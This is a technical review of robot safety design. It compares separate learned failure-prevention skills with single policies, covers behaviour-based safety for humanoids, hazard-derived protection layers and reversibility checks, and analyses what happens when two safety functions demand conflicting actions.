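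A fixed rule chooses between the trained skills. If nothing is risky, the robot stirs. If several failures threaten at once, it deals with overturning first, then spilling, then sliding. Ak and colleagues ranked the failures by how badly each would spoil the stirring, and they note that the right order depends on the setting. With a pan on a hot stove, keeping the pan in place would matter more than preventing a spill.

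In a sample run that Ak and colleagues describe, the bowl starts out of place and the robot pushes it back with the spoon. The push tilts the bowl, so the skill for preventing overturning takes over until the bowl is steady. The robot then finishes moving the bowl and starts to stir. Later, the bowl slides just as a ball is about to spill, and the robot deals with the ball first.

### Safer, but worse at stirring

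For comparison, the researchers trained a single policy with the bowl free to move. Its reward was the stirring reward plus the three safety rewards. They ran each system 20 times for about 50 seconds. The stirring score is the total distance in metres that the balls moved.

| System | Stirring score | Spills per run | Average slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring skill alone | 251 | 2.20 | 11 cm |
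| Stirring skill and three prevention skills | 160 | 0.20 | 5 cm |
| Single policy | 127 | 0.15 | 2.2 cm |

Both safer systems prevented more than 90% of the spills but stirred much less than the stirring skill did alone. One had four spills in 20 runs and the other had three, which is a negligible difference. The single policy let the bowl slide less than half as far as the other system did. This difference is probably not due to chance, because the results varied very little between runs.

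The single policy was safer partly because it stirred less thoroughly. The separate skills moved the balls 26% further in total. The single policy moved the spoon back and forth in a narrow area instead of in circles, so the balls hardly changed places.

The reward weights may explain this cautious behaviour. With the bowl free, the stirring skill earned about 0.25 per step, while the three safety rewards together were worth up to 3. If training used the same units as the reported score, one risky step took away as much reward as the single policy could earn in four steps of vigorous stirring. Lower safety weights would probably have produced more stirring and more spills. The researchers report only one set of weights, so it is unclear whether another set would have outperformed the separate skills at both stirring and avoiding spills.

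In other respects, the comparison favoured the separate skills. Each of the four skills trained for 1,500 episodes, while the single policy apparently trained for 1,500 in total. According to the paper, the single policy had the same training setup as the stirring skill, apart from the reward and the free bowl. Taken literally, this means its training episodes did not start in risky states and it had no direct measurement of how far the bowl had tilted or slid. A single policy with the same information and as much practice might have done better.

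### Safety skills that get in the way

In these tests, the bowl never overturned when the robot used only the stirring skill. Ak and colleagues explain that the bowl overturns when the robot pushes the bowl itself, which it does only when using the skill against sliding. One safety skill therefore created a danger that another had to prevent. The bowl also never overturned with all the skills in place, but the researchers did not test the system without the skill against overturning, so it is unclear how much that skill helped.

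A prevention skill can also keep control for too long. When the researchers fixed the bowl in place and added only the skill against spilling, spills fell from 4.55 to 0.10 per run, but the stirring score fell from 329 to 87. They found that the stirring score depended heavily on how quickly a prevention skill reduced its risk, because the robot cannot stir until the risk has passed.

The delay became permanent in some tests on a real Baxter robot. The skills were transferred from simulation, and a depth camera tracked the bowl. The camera could not track every ball, so the risk of a spill was estimated from the highest point of the bowl's contents. When started in a risky state, the robot got out easily and went back to stirring. In two-minute runs, it worked as intended if the bowl was no more than about 70% full. With a fuller bowl, it could not easily lower the contents enough and got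 stuck trying to prevent a spill. Sometimes balls popped out in ways that none of the risk estimates could detect.

The researchers judged the real robot's performance by watching it, so these tests do not provide a failure rate. They do reveal a problem that a robot carrying soup could easily have. If someone fills the bowl to the brim, the spill function may never return control, and the robot will need another option, such as asking a person to remove some soup. SMOF's permissiveness test is designed to find situations like this before anyone builds the robot.

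### Learning one thing at a time

Researchers had compared learning separate behaviours with learning a single policy long before this, mainly to see how well robots did their tasks. In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell described OBELIX, a small wheeled robot that learned to push cardboard boxes across a laboratory. It had separate behaviours for finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck when jammed against a wall. The researchers decided when each behaviour could act and gave getting unstuck the highest priority. The robot learned each behaviour by trial and error, with a separate reward for each. The reward for getting unstuck was 1 if the robot moved forward again and −3 if it remained stuck.

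Mahadevan and Connell also trained a single policy for the whole job. Over 2,000 steps, the robot with separate behaviours spent 72 steps pushing a box with one learning algorithm and 65 with another. The robot with a single policy spent 35 and 27. But it earned rewards only for pushing a box, while the robot with separate behaviours also earned them for approaching boxes and freeing itself. They consider simple, frequent rewards an advantage of dividing the task. A designer could give a single policy such rewards too, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the division itself.

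Getting unstuck was the behaviour most like a safety function, and it was the only one where random movements worked almost as well as learning. If almost any movement gets the robot out of trouble, training a separate avoidance policy gains little.

Togelius (2004), in *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller*, found a much larger difference. His simulated robot had to avoid obstacles, learn from feedback which of two lights was correct, and drive to it. He started with 30 random neural networks. Each generation, he replaced the worse half with copies of the better half and made random changes to all but the best five. With one network for the whole task, the average score after 100 generations was no better than zero.

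Next, Togelius evolved a network that only sought the light, froze it and added a second network that could take control of the wheels to avoid obstacles. The second network avoided obstacles decently within about five generations. He then froze it too and added a third network for learning, which stopped improving after about 30 generations. The order of training mattered as well as the division of the task between networks. When all three networks evolved at the same time, they did not learn the task. When a single network learned to seek the light before he introduced obstacles, it did not learn to avoid them and lost its ability to find the light.

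He also tested whether keeping the networks separate limited their performance. He let all three change together for another 100 generations, with and without new connections between them, but the score did not improve. He calls this a weak indication that combining them has no benefit. Hitting an obstacle only stopped the simulated robot, so a low score reflected lost time rather than damage.

Training order also mattered when the stirring robot used both arms. In *Çift Kollu Robotlarda Derin Deterministik Politika Gradyanı ile Hata Önleme*, Menekşe, Ak and Sarıel (2024) had one simulated arm stir 180 balls while the other held the bowl. The average spillage score was 2.55 when the holding arm had learned its job beforehand and 38.95 when both arms learned at the same time, which was not much better than the 51.55 for one arm working alone. The stirring scores were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.03, respectively.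 The researchers attribute the difference to the added difficulty of two policies learning different goals at once. However, the holding arm that learned beforehand had extra training, and the study did not include a single policy that controlled both arms.

In this version the safety skill never interrupts the task, because the second arm holds the bowl while the first stirs. A soup robot with a free arm could do the same, but it can't use a second body to avoid a collision.

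### Letting the robot learn only safe movements

A robot with one arm can sometimes work and stay safe at the same time too. Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018), in *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, used an arm with seven joints, which can often move its hand to the same place in several ways. They ranked safety tasks, such as avoiding obstacles, above the movement the robot was learning. The learned policy could move the arm only in ways that didn't disturb the higher-ranked tasks (the null space of those tasks).

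Each task sets a limit of the form $A\dot{q} \le b$. Here $\dot{q}$ is the list of joint speeds, and the matrix $A$ converts them into the speed of something that matters for the task, such as how fast the hand is approaching an obstacle. The controller starts with the highest-ranked task and works down. At rank $p$ it solves

$$\min_{\dot{q},\,s_p}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|s_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\dot{q}\|^2\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_i\dot{q} \le b_i + s_i^* \ \ (i<p), \qquad A_p\dot{q} \le b_p + s_p.$$

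The slack $s_p$ is how far the robot misses the limit at rank $p$, and $\lambda$ discourages very high joint speeds. Once the controller has found the smallest slack for a task, it fixes this value as $s_i^*$, and lower-ranked tasks cannot increase it. If the learned policy tries a wild movement that would take the hand into a wall, the controller carries out only as much of the movement as the collision limit allows.

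Lundell and colleagues tested this in simulation by having an arm learn to reach a target near an obstacle. They ran ten trials with an avoidance task and ten without, allowing up to 300 attempts per trial. The arm hit something in four of the trials without the avoidance task and in none of the trials with it. It did not learn to reach the target in any of the 20 trials. When the researchers kept the avoidance task and also restricted the hand to a plane containing the target, the arm learned to reach it in all ten trials, after an average of 84 attempts. The restriction sped up learning by reducing the number of values to learn from 747 to 98.

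A real ABB YuMi robot then learned to grasp a box in an average of 16 attempts and an oddly shaped toy in 39, again with restrictions on how the gripper could move. It succeeded in all ten trials with each object.

Engineers wrote the safety tasks by hand, so these results support separating safety from learning but do not show whether a robot should learn its safety skills separately. Like the hand-written rules of a safety monitor, the limits also work only for obstacles that the robot has detected. If someone moves into the arm faster than it can retreat, the controller will use the slack and violate the collision limit, though by as little as it can.

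### Adding a skill after a new failure

Ak and colleagues think that modularity is especially useful when a robot encounters a danger that its designers did not foresee. They first trained a skill to prevent spills from a bowl that was fixed in place, so that spilling was the only risk. They then released the bowl and added skills to prevent sliding and overturning, without retraining any earlier skill. They also used the overturning skill in a system for pushing objects and report that it worked. The sliding skill is harder to reuse because it pushes the bowl from the inside, which works only with containers.

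*Zetta ζ* (Ding, Mi and colleagues, August 2026) automates a similar process for robots that use foundation models. Zetta leaves the robot's main policy unchanged. It runs the policy many times, groups the failed attempts by cause and writes a critic and a recovery for each cause. Each critic is a short program that checks for early signs of a known failure, such as a collision or a lack of progress, while the robot is moving. When a critic detects such a sign, a separate AI model approves or rejects the recovery. Zetta keeps a new critic and recovery only if they increase the success rate and also help in attempts that it did not use to write them.

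Ding and colleagues tested Zetta on two sets of simulated household tasks. On LIBERO-Pro, its success rate rose from 34.5% to 90.8% over several rounds, and on RoboCasa it rose from 73.6% to 93.6%. Some tasks improved suddenly once Zetta found the right critic and recovery. Success at putting a wine bottle in a bowl, for instance, rose from 15% to 95%. The skills also transferred to similar tasks: those learned from moving an object to or from a stove raised success on a related task at a sink from 58% to 82% without further training.

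A robot can fail in these ways without hurting anyone, for example by leaving a wine bottle on the table. It can also hit someone's hand and still succeed at putting the bottle in the bowl. Zetta's rule for keeping critics could even reject one that prevents injuries. Suppose a new critic prevents one injury in 10,000 attempts but makes 1% of attempts fail by interrupting them unnecessarily. The success rate would fall, so Zetta would reject the critic. To use the same process for safety, the designer would need to count injuries separately and accept a somewhat lower success rate.

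Zetta also learns about a failure only after it has happened many times, which is acceptable in simulation but not around people. The improvement over the rounds shows that adding modules to a fixed policy can be very effective, but not whether training the main policy on the same failures would have worked as well.

### The case for a single mechanism

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (October 2026), Ju, Peters and Arenz see separate recovery policies as a burden because they need additional controllers and rules for switching between them, and designers usually don't train the whole system together. They want a single safety mechanism that trains together with the task policy.

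They train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through a set number of future steps without a failure that ends the run. A filter then makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the critic's safety value $h$ from falling too fast:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge h(x_t) - \eta\,\big(h(x_t) - \gamma_c\big).$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the lowest value the designer considers safe, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the robot may approach it. If $h = 3$, $\gamma_c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, $h$ may fall no lower than 2.6 at the next step. The permitted fall shrinks to zero as $h$ approaches 1.

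A formula gives the corrected action directly, so training can calculate how a change to the policy would affect that action. Training also rewards the policy for needing fewer corrections, and the robot gradually learns to avoid situations where the filter has to act.

The stirring robot shows the problem this is meant to solve. It learned to stir with the bowl fixed in place, so it never learned to push more gently. It slides the bowl away, the prevention skill brings it back, and the cycle repeats. But this problem can be addressed with separate policies. Kiemel and colleagues trained an arm on its tasks with an avoidance policy already in place, so the arm could learn to avoid risks during those tasks too.

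In simulation, Ju and colleagues pushed the robot, added random errors to its actions and tested it on flat and uneven ground. They report that their method succeeded substantially more often than an ordinary policy trained under varied conditions and a policy with an earlier kind of safety filter. The paper does not compare the method with a robot that has a separate recovery policy, so its results do not show that removing that policy makes a robot safer. Looking further ahead made the critic harder to train, and the critic could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

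The experiments concern a robot losing its balance, and the formula handles one constraint at a time. To protect against spills and collisions as well, the designer would have to combine all the dangers into one safety value or find an action that satisfies several constraints at once. Small corrections may also not be enough in an emergency, when a robot needs to do something quite different from its task.

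An intermediate design has one avoidance policy for all the dangers. Kutay, Ak and Sariel (2023), in *Hata Önleme Politikalarinin Çekişmeli Öǧrenilmesi* ("Adversarial Learning of Failure Prevention Policies"), tried this with a humanoid stirring a bowl. They first trained adversarial policies to cause failures by overturning the bowl, sliding it or spilling its contents. They then used these policies to put the robot in danger while a single protective policy learned to reduce the risks, and they report that this made the stirring safer. If one protective policy can match three separate skills, it may be useful to divide dangers when creating practice situations but unnecessary to divide the robot's responses.

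### The missing comparisons

The case for a separate avoidance policy for each class of risk depends most on a comparison with one avoidance policy for all risks, which Ak and colleagues did not make. Their single policy had to stir as well as prevent failures, so the effect of separating safety from the task cannot be distinguished from the effect of separating the dangers from each other. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that separating avoidance from the task worked much better than using a single policy for both, but they did not use a different avoidance policy for each danger. Their scores also cannot be compared directly with the stirring results.

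The bowl would be a convenient test of all three designs. Each would need the same measurements, total amount of training and practice in risky states. Researchers would also need to train each design several times with a range of safety weights, then compare spills between versions that stir equally well, because a robot can look safe simply by hardly moving the spoon. Removing one prevention skill at a time would show which skills help and which mainly correct problems caused by the others.

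Such a test should also vary the number of dangers. Ak and colleagues argue that a single policy works less well as the number of objectives grows, but they tested only three dangers, and their single policy handled them. If they are right, separate skills should gain an advantage as researchers add dangers such as a hot pan, a fragile bowl or a person reaching in. But each new skill could also interfere with the existing ones, as the skill against sliding did when it made the bowl tip.

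## Which robots have been built with separate safety behaviours?

The stirring robot had three safety skills for a single task. A few research groups have designed robots with safety behaviours for everything the robot does, including walking, reaching and standing idle. These designs show how the parts of such a robot can fit together, but they provide very little evidence about learned safety functions because people programmed nearly all of the behaviours by hand.

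### A humanoid with nine safety behaviours

The most complete of these designs is for humanoids, which are harder to protect than wheeled robots because they can move only by taking steps and must keep their balance throughout. Scianca, Ferrari and colleagues (2021), in *A behavior-based framework for safe deployment of humanoid robots*, begin with what the robot is doing, which they call its context. There are five contexts:

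- idle
- locomotion, which includes climbing stairs
- manipulation, when the robot stands and works with its hands
- observation, when it stands and looks for something
- error, when it waits for a person to restart it

The context determines which safety behaviours are available. Each behaviour has a trigger, an action and a condition that ends it. The triggers depend on six things the robot must be able to detect: the distance to the nearest unexpected object (one not on its map), whether that object is moving, any unexpected contact, the risk of a fall, surfaces within reach that it could hold on to, and the battery level.

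| Behaviour | Contexts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All except error | An unexpected object is very close, something touches the robot, or the battery is low | Stop everything as fast as balance allows |
| Self-protect | All except error | A fall is unavoidable | Fall in a way that limits the damage |
| Stop | Locomotion | A moving object is nearby | Come to a smooth standstill |
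| Evade | Idle | A moving object is closer | Walk backwards, away from it |
| Add contact | Idle, manipulation, observation | A fall is possible and there is a surface within reach | Hold on to the surface |
| Track | Idle, observation | A moving object is nearby | Keep the camera on it |
| Scan | Idle, locomotion, manipulation | On by default | Watch the surroundings, the path or the hands |
| Adapt footsteps | Locomotion | A stationary object is in the way | Step around it |
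| Scale velocity and force | Manipulation | A moving object is close | Work more slowly and gently |

Scianca and colleagues group the behaviours by how much they interrupt the robot's work. Halt and self-protect are overrides, which end the task and leave the robot in the error context. Stop, evade, add contact and track are temporary overrides, so the robot can resume its task once the danger has passed. The last three behaviours in the table are proactive and change how the robot works without interrupting it.

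Five distances determine when the robot responds to an object:

$$d^{\text{track}} > d^{\text{evade}} > d^{\text{adapt}} > d^{\text{scale}} > d^{\text{halt}}.$$

An idle robot watches an approaching person from the first distance, retreats at the second and halts at the last.

The robot does not have exactly one safety function for each class of risk. Collisions have several behaviours, from slowing the hands to halting. Falls have two, one for a moderate risk and one for a fall that the robot can no longer prevent. The robot also halts for several different dangers, including a low battery.

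A state machine, which is a list of permitted states with rules for moving between them, switches the behaviours on and off. Each state combines a context with the behaviours active in it, such as "locomotion, track, evade". There are only 21 states, so an engineer can read the whole list and confirm that every temporary override eventually leads back to normal operation.

### From noticing a person to going back to work

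Scianca and colleagues demonstrated the design in a simulation of HRP-4, a humanoid 1.5 m tall. At first the robot is idle and scans its surroundings. At 9 seconds a person comes within 5 m, and the robot follows them with its camera. At 25 seconds the person is within 3 m, so the robot walks backwards, which keeps the person in view. At 29 seconds the robot comes within 1.5 m of a cylinder and changes its footsteps to avoid the obstacle while still retreating.

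At 37 seconds the person is more than 3 m away again. The robot takes three seconds to stop and keeps watching until the person is 5 m away, at 44 seconds. It then goes back to scanning. At 49 seconds it receives a command to walk to a target, which it reaches after stepping around the cylinder and a green block.

This robot had no task when the person arrived. If it had been walking, it would have had to stop first, because it cannot watch a person and the ground ahead at the same time. After the person left, it would have stayed idle until a supervisory program told it to continue walking.

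The distance at which evasion starts determines how close the person can get. Suppose that a person walks straight towards the robot, and that the robot backs away at the same speed along a circle of radius $R$. They are closest when the person reaches the spot where the robot started. By then the robot has walked an arc of length $d^{\text{evade}}$, so the distance between them is

$$d_{\min} = R\sqrt{2\left(1 - \cos\frac{d^{\text{evade}}}{R}\right)}.$$

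With a radius of 1.33 m, a robot that starts to retreat at 3 m stays at least 2.4 m from the person.

The calculation does not hold if the person is faster than the robot. In a later set of simulations, the robot retreated at 0.3 m/s and halted if anyone came within 1 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would get from 3 m to 1 m in about 1.5 seconds, even if the robot backed straight away. The robot would then halt and wait for someone to restart it.

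The written definitions also seem to leave a gap. Stop starts only when a moving object is between the tracking distance and the evasion distance, and evade starts only when the robot is idle. If someone stepped out of a doorway 2 m from a walking robot, neither would start, and the robot would keep walking until the person was close enough to trigger halt. This is probably an oversight, because elsewhere the paper describes the robot as stopping before it tracks anything within the tracking distance. A model checker like the one engineers used on the airport robot's rules could find such a gap automatically.

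Halt and stop both change the speed command sent to a single walking controller, which plans the next few steps and keeps the robot balanced. Protection against falling therefore depends on this controller, which all the walking behaviours share, as well as on the two behaviours designed for falls. In a second simulation, the robot was walking at 0.4 m/s when it received each command. With stop it slowed smoothly over two seconds, while with halt it stopped at once and almost bounced back.

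### Crossing a simulated crowd

To measure how much the safety behaviours slow the robot down, the researchers had the simulated HRP-4 walk to a target in an area 25 m square while between one and ten people crossed its path at random. They repeated each run without the safety behaviours, using a standard method that steers the robot as if obstacles repelled it. They ran each combination ten times.

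| People crossing | Runs completed with safety behaviours | Runs completed with the standard method | Average time with safety behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 s |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 113 s |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 114 s |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 128 s |

With the safety behaviours, the robot completed 39 of its 40 runs, compared with 29 for the standard method, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety behaviours also faced a stricter test. A run with them failed if the robot had to halt, which happened when someone came within 1 m, while a run with the standard method failed only if there was a collision. However, the simulation ended as soon as the robot halted, so it could not show whether the person would then have walked into the robot.

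The simulated people walked at 0.2 m/s, which is slower than the robot's retreat and about an eighth of a brisk walking pace. They were therefore much easier to avoid than people in a kitchen would be. The paper gives no completion times for the standard method, so it is unclear how much time the safety behaviours add. The reported times show only that the robot took 43% longer with ten people than with one.

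The only safety behaviours used in these runs were stop, evade and halt, which all protect against collisions. The results are therefore evidence for having several responses to one class of risk, but not for having separate safety functions for different classes.

The researchers also tested the design on a real NAO, a 58 cm humanoid. A second NAO, which a person steered with a gamepad, stood in for the approaching human. The first robot began watching it at 1 m and retreating at 0.6 m, then stopped once the second had moved away. In another experiment, a NAO walking at 0.08 m/s stepped around a wooden panel. The paper reports that other trials were consistently successful but does not give their number, and it presents the experiments as a proof of concept. None of the reported simulations or experiments used "self-protect", "add contact" or "scale velocity and force", so the protection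 against falls remains untested.

Scianca and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The design assumes that people and robots share a space but do not touch or work together. If several robots use it, each will treat the others as moving obstacles and may retreat unnecessarily. The robot also cannot walk and use its hands at the same time, because the design treats these as separate contexts, so it does not cover the soup robot's main task, carrying a bowl across a room. The researchers expect a combined context to be fairly easy to add, but they would also have to decide how each behaviour should change when the robot's hands are full. Walking backwards with hot soup, for instance, may be more dangerous than standing still.

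### From hazards to safety policies

In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) derive their safety rules from an analysis of hazards. They break the robot's task into small steps and examine each step with a version of HAZOP for software. They then go through a checklist of things that have little to do with the task, such as rugs on which wheels slip, children who climb on the robot and deaf users who cannot hear spoken instructions. They wrote the checklist by imagining a robot at work in a factory, a restaurant and a home.

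For each hazard whose estimated risk is too high, the engineers write a safety requirement. They turn each requirement that software can enforce into one or more safety policies, which are rules that allow or restrict certain movements based on the robot's state and sensor readings. One policy slows the robot if it detects a person while carrying an object.

The sensors may be wrong about the person, so each reading comes with a confidence value. The confidence that a policy requires depends on the risk:

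$$c_{\text{allow}} = s \cdot \max(r_h, r_m, r_f), \qquad c_{\text{restrict}} = 1 - c_{\text{allow}}.$$

Here $s$ is a weight for severity, and $r_h$, $r_m$ and $r_f$ are weights for the risk to humans, movable objects and fixed objects. For the robot carrying an object near a person, $s$ is 1.5 and the largest risk weight is 0.5, so $c_{\text{allow}}$ is 0.75 and $c_{\text{restrict}}$ is 0.25. The robot slows down even if it is only 25% confident that someone is there. A more serious risk would lower this threshold further. The engineers chose the weights using their own judgement and expect to revise them as they analyse more examples.

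The policies run in a protection layer between the robot's control software and its motors. The layer blocks any movement command that a policy forbids. It treats driving forwards and backwards as separate movements, so a policy can stop the robot from approaching a danger while still letting it move away.

The researchers applied the method to a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot with a gripper. The robot had to collect parts, inspect them and carry them 3 m to one of two conveyors. In one version of the task, a person handed it the parts. The analysis produced 22 safety policies. Three abort the task, 14 stop some or all of the robot's movements and five slow it down. Seven of the 22 came from the checklist, including one that detects a wet floor and one that detects an unexpected change in weight, which could mean someone has put something on the robot.

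Each policy covers its own hazard, but the layer can respond in only three ways, none of which actively gets the robot out of danger. The ordinary control software does that by checking which policies are active and selecting a suitable routine, such as driving around an obstruction or negotiating with a person. A fault in one of these routines cannot cause the robot to make a movement that the layer has blocked, but it can leave the robot standing in the way. The soup robot would also need a gentler way to stop.

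### Testing the protection layer with deliberate faults

Woodman and colleagues tested the layer by adding faults to the system. While the robot was at a table, 72 seconds into its task, they made the control software request a forward movement. The policy for tables was active, so the layer blocked the request and prevented a collision. They acknowledge that this result was expected, since the policy always blocks forward movement when it detects a table. The test is relevant to learning robots because the layer would block a bad command from a learned task policy in the same way.

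They also simulated faults in an ultrasonic distance sensor. Two false readings in quick succession made the sensor's output less consistent, which lowered the confidence value below the required 0.7 and triggered the safety policy. When the sensor failed completely, the system detected the failure and set the confidence to −999.

The rule printed in the paper does not match this test. It stops the robot only if the distance is below 200 mm and the confidence is at least 0.7, so it would not stop the robot if the sensor were faulty. In the accompanying text, however, the robot stops if either the distance or the confidence is too low. This may just be a mistake in the printed version, but it shows that a short, readable rule can still be wrong.

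The policy that detects people was the slowest. Over 20 trials, the layer took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the robot's movement after a person stood in front of it. In that time, the robot would travel about 3 cm at its maximum speed of 0.15 m/s, while the soup robot would travel 22 cm at 1.0 m/s. The average delay is not enough to set a safe distance, because the robot has to stop in time even when the delay is unusually long.

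The layer uses the same sensors as the control software, so a speed sensor that reads too low could mislead both, much as a wrong map could have misled both the airport robot and its monitor. Woodman and colleagues recommend adding extra or different sensors wherever this could happen.

The robot's performance could not be compared with and without the protection layer, because the control software cannot decide what to do without information from the layer. In his later doctoral thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction*, Woodman reports experiments on physical hardware as well as in simulation and concludes that the system kept the robot safe while leaving it available for work most of the time.

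### Refusing actions that the robot cannot undo

An engineer can write a safety policy only for a hazard that someone has thought of. Gavšin's thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Tallinn University of Technology, 2011), adds a backup for all other situations, based on the principle "Don't do things you can't undo".

Before the robot acts, a safety module checks whether any of the designer's rules apply. If one does, the module follows it. If none does, the module estimates how much effort it would take to undo the action and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to push a chair aside and has no rule about chairs. If the robot can go around the chair and push it back with reasonable effort, the module allows the push and adds returning the chair to the robot's plan.

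The robot can estimate how hard an action would be to reverse by comparing the situation with earlier ones in which it tried the same action and then tried to reverse it, or by simulating the action and the return to the starting point. In simulations, the first method led two different robots to avoid obstacles without a specific rule for doing so. In experiments with simulated and real robots, the second method let a robot cover more of the floor by pushing a movable obstacle in ways it could reverse.

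The backup is close to a global constraint because it applies the same test to every action the rules do not cover. It would correctly stop the soup robot from tipping its bowl over the carpet, but would also stop the robot from pouring soup into a plate. Gavšin accepts that many useful actions, such as cleaning a floor, are irreversible, and expects the designer to permit them with specific rules.

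The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the robot drives into someone's foot and then backs up to where it started, it may classify the movement as reversible unless it also records that it has hurt someone. The test is also of little use when doing nothing is dangerous. Gavšin notes that a robot guided only by reversibility would do nothing in most environments, but a robot that is starting to tip over has to act.

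### Choosing a response with a learned model

In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, a study from the University of Michigan and NASA's Johnson Space Center, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to choose how a robot responds to each hazard. They first used red teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses, to explore what could go wrong. They used a simple chatbot to generate questions about their description of a task, such as whether the robot could meet the conditions for each action, and ChatGPT to suggest improvements. One of the researchers narrowed the suggestions to between two and five at each stage.

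The researchers used what they learned to train one model for a lunar habitat and another for a household. Each was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which predicted how useful each possible response would be. When its cameras detected a hazard, the robot carried out the response predicted to be most useful.

The right response depended on the setting. When a person entered the workspace in the mock lunar habitat, the robot, iMETRO, aborted its task. In the household, the humanoid Valkyrie kept working but moved more slowly while a person walked through. The robots could also ask for help, as iMETRO did when a sample fell out of its reach. The design separates the hazards, but a single model chooses the response in each setting, so it has no separate avoidance policy for each class of risk.

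iMETRO responded successfully in all seven of its trials and Valkyrie in three of five. In the failed trials, the lighting changed how colours appeared to the cameras, and Valkyrie did not detect the hazard. Whenever the robots identified a hazard correctly, they dealt with it. Better avoidance policies would therefore not have prevented these failures. With only 12 trials, the overall success rate of 83% is also very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 98%.

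The study also included 400 planning tasks in eight imagined settings, without a physical robot. The researchers took possible failures from independent documents and checked whether a standard planning program could reach the goal despite them. It succeeded in 350 tasks, so the team's task descriptions usually contained a suitable response. Its success rate was 98% for the lunar habitat but only 64% for a setting in which a robot had to protect people from a nuclear missile. Plans that succeed in this test may still fail on a real robot.

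### Few trials and no global constraint

| Test | Number of trials | People present | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scianca and colleagues, simulated HRP-4 in a crowd | 40 | Simulated | Standard obstacle avoidance |
| Scianca and colleagues, real NAO | Two described in detail | None in the robot's path | Nothing |
| Woodman and colleagues, simulated PeopleBot | One blocked command, three sensor faults, 20 timing trials | Simulated | Nothing |
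| Sheetz and colleagues, real iMETRO and Valkyrie | 12 | Real people in some trials | Nothing |

None of these tests compared separate safety behaviours with a global constraint. The standard method in the crowd simulation handled only collisions and had no equivalent of halting or backing away at a set distance. The HRP-4 may have done better simply because it kept farther away from people. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same sensors, distances and range of movements, with one robot using separate behaviours and the other a single policy that keeps total risk low.

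There were also far too few runs to show that serious accidents are rare. A robot that completes 40 runs without a collision could still collide in about 7% of runs in the long term, while the soup robot's collision budget was one in 10,000.

In the robot tests, the researchers also knew what the hazards would be. They wrote a trigger for a table or an approaching person, then tested the robot with that same hazard. This is a sensible way to check that the software works as intended, but it cannot show how the robot would cope with a hazard its designers had missed. Sheetz and colleagues came closest to testing this in their planning tasks, because the failures came from documents written by other people. In a similar test on a physical robot, outsiders would choose the hazards and keep them secret from the designers until the day of the test.

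The humanoid's tests also never involved two classes of risk at once. The simulated HRP-4 had to step around the cylinder while retreating from the person, but both behaviours were there to prevent collisions. No reported test had a person approaching while the robot was losing its balance.

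## What happens when two safety functions demand different actions?

A robot can have a sound safety function for every danger and still have no safe action when two dangers arise together. This is the most serious technical objection to separate safety functions, because making each function more accurate does not solve the problem.

### A person in the doorway

The soup robot is driving at 1.0 m/s when a person steps out of a doorway 3 m ahead and walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. After the robot's reaction time of 0.2 seconds, they are 2.48 m apart. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, the robot must brake at 0.85 m/s² or more to stop by the time the person reaches it, but braking harder than 0.5 m/s² spills the soup.

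| Braking | Distance to the person when the robot stops | Compared with the soup's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.72 m too little | At the limit |
| 0.85 m/s² | About 1 cm | 0.35 m/s² too much |
| 2 m/s² | 1.43 m | 1.5 m/s² too much |

The robot can meet either requirement alone, but no braking rate meets both. Swerving would not help much, because sideways acceleration moves the soup too. At 0.5 m/s², the robot could move only about 23 cm to the side before it reached the person.

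If the robot had slowed to about 0.66 m/s before it reached the doorway, gentle braking would have been enough. In general, if someone could appear $d$ metres ahead, the robot's speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$v^2 + 3.4v + 0.32 \le d.$$

This allows the robot to move at 1.0 m/s if nobody can appear closer than 4.72 m, at 0.66 m/s if that distance is 3 m, and at 0.44 m/s if it is 2 m. The robot needs 0.56 m to slow gently from 1.0 to 0.66 m/s, so it has to start slowing before the doorway.

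The rule to slow down 3 m from a doorway follows only from combining the person's speed with how hard the robot can brake without spilling the soup. The collision function alone wouldn't slow the robot there, because with hard braking the robot needs only 1.57 m to stop for the person. The spill function alone wouldn't slow it either, because soup doesn't spill at a steady speed.

### Why separate margins are too optimistic

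Let $m_i(\pi)$ be the smallest safety margin for risk $i$ that the robot will have from now on if it follows policy $\pi$ and the worst possible disturbances occur. A positive margin means the robot is safe, the opposite of the sign convention in λ-Reachability. A safety function designed for risk $i$ alone can achieve at best

$$V_i = \max_{\pi} m_i(\pi),$$

while a robot that has to avoid every danger at once can achieve at best

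$$V_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\pi} \min_i m_i(\pi).$$

The joint margin can never be larger than the smallest separate one:

$$V_{\text{joint}} \le \min_i V_i.$$

This is because, for every policy and every risk $i$, the policy's smallest margin is no larger than its margin for risk $i$, which is no larger than $V_i$. The same bound therefore applies to the best policy. The two sides are equal only if a single policy does as well on the combined test as the separate policies do on theirs.

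In the doorway, the robot gets its best collision margin, 1.43 m, by braking at 2 m/s², and its best spill margin, 0.5 m/s², by not braking. Both margins are positive, so each function would classify the situation as safe. Comparing them requires a conversion between their units. If 1 m counts as much as 1 m/s², the best compromise is to brake at 0.765 m/s², which gives a joint margin of −0.265. A different conversion would change the joint margin, but it would still be negative.

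So a state can be in the safe set for collisions and the safe set for spills without being in a safe set for both. If a designer trains two safety critics separately, each with its own avoidance policy, and uses the more pessimistic estimate, that estimate will therefore still be too optimistic in some states.

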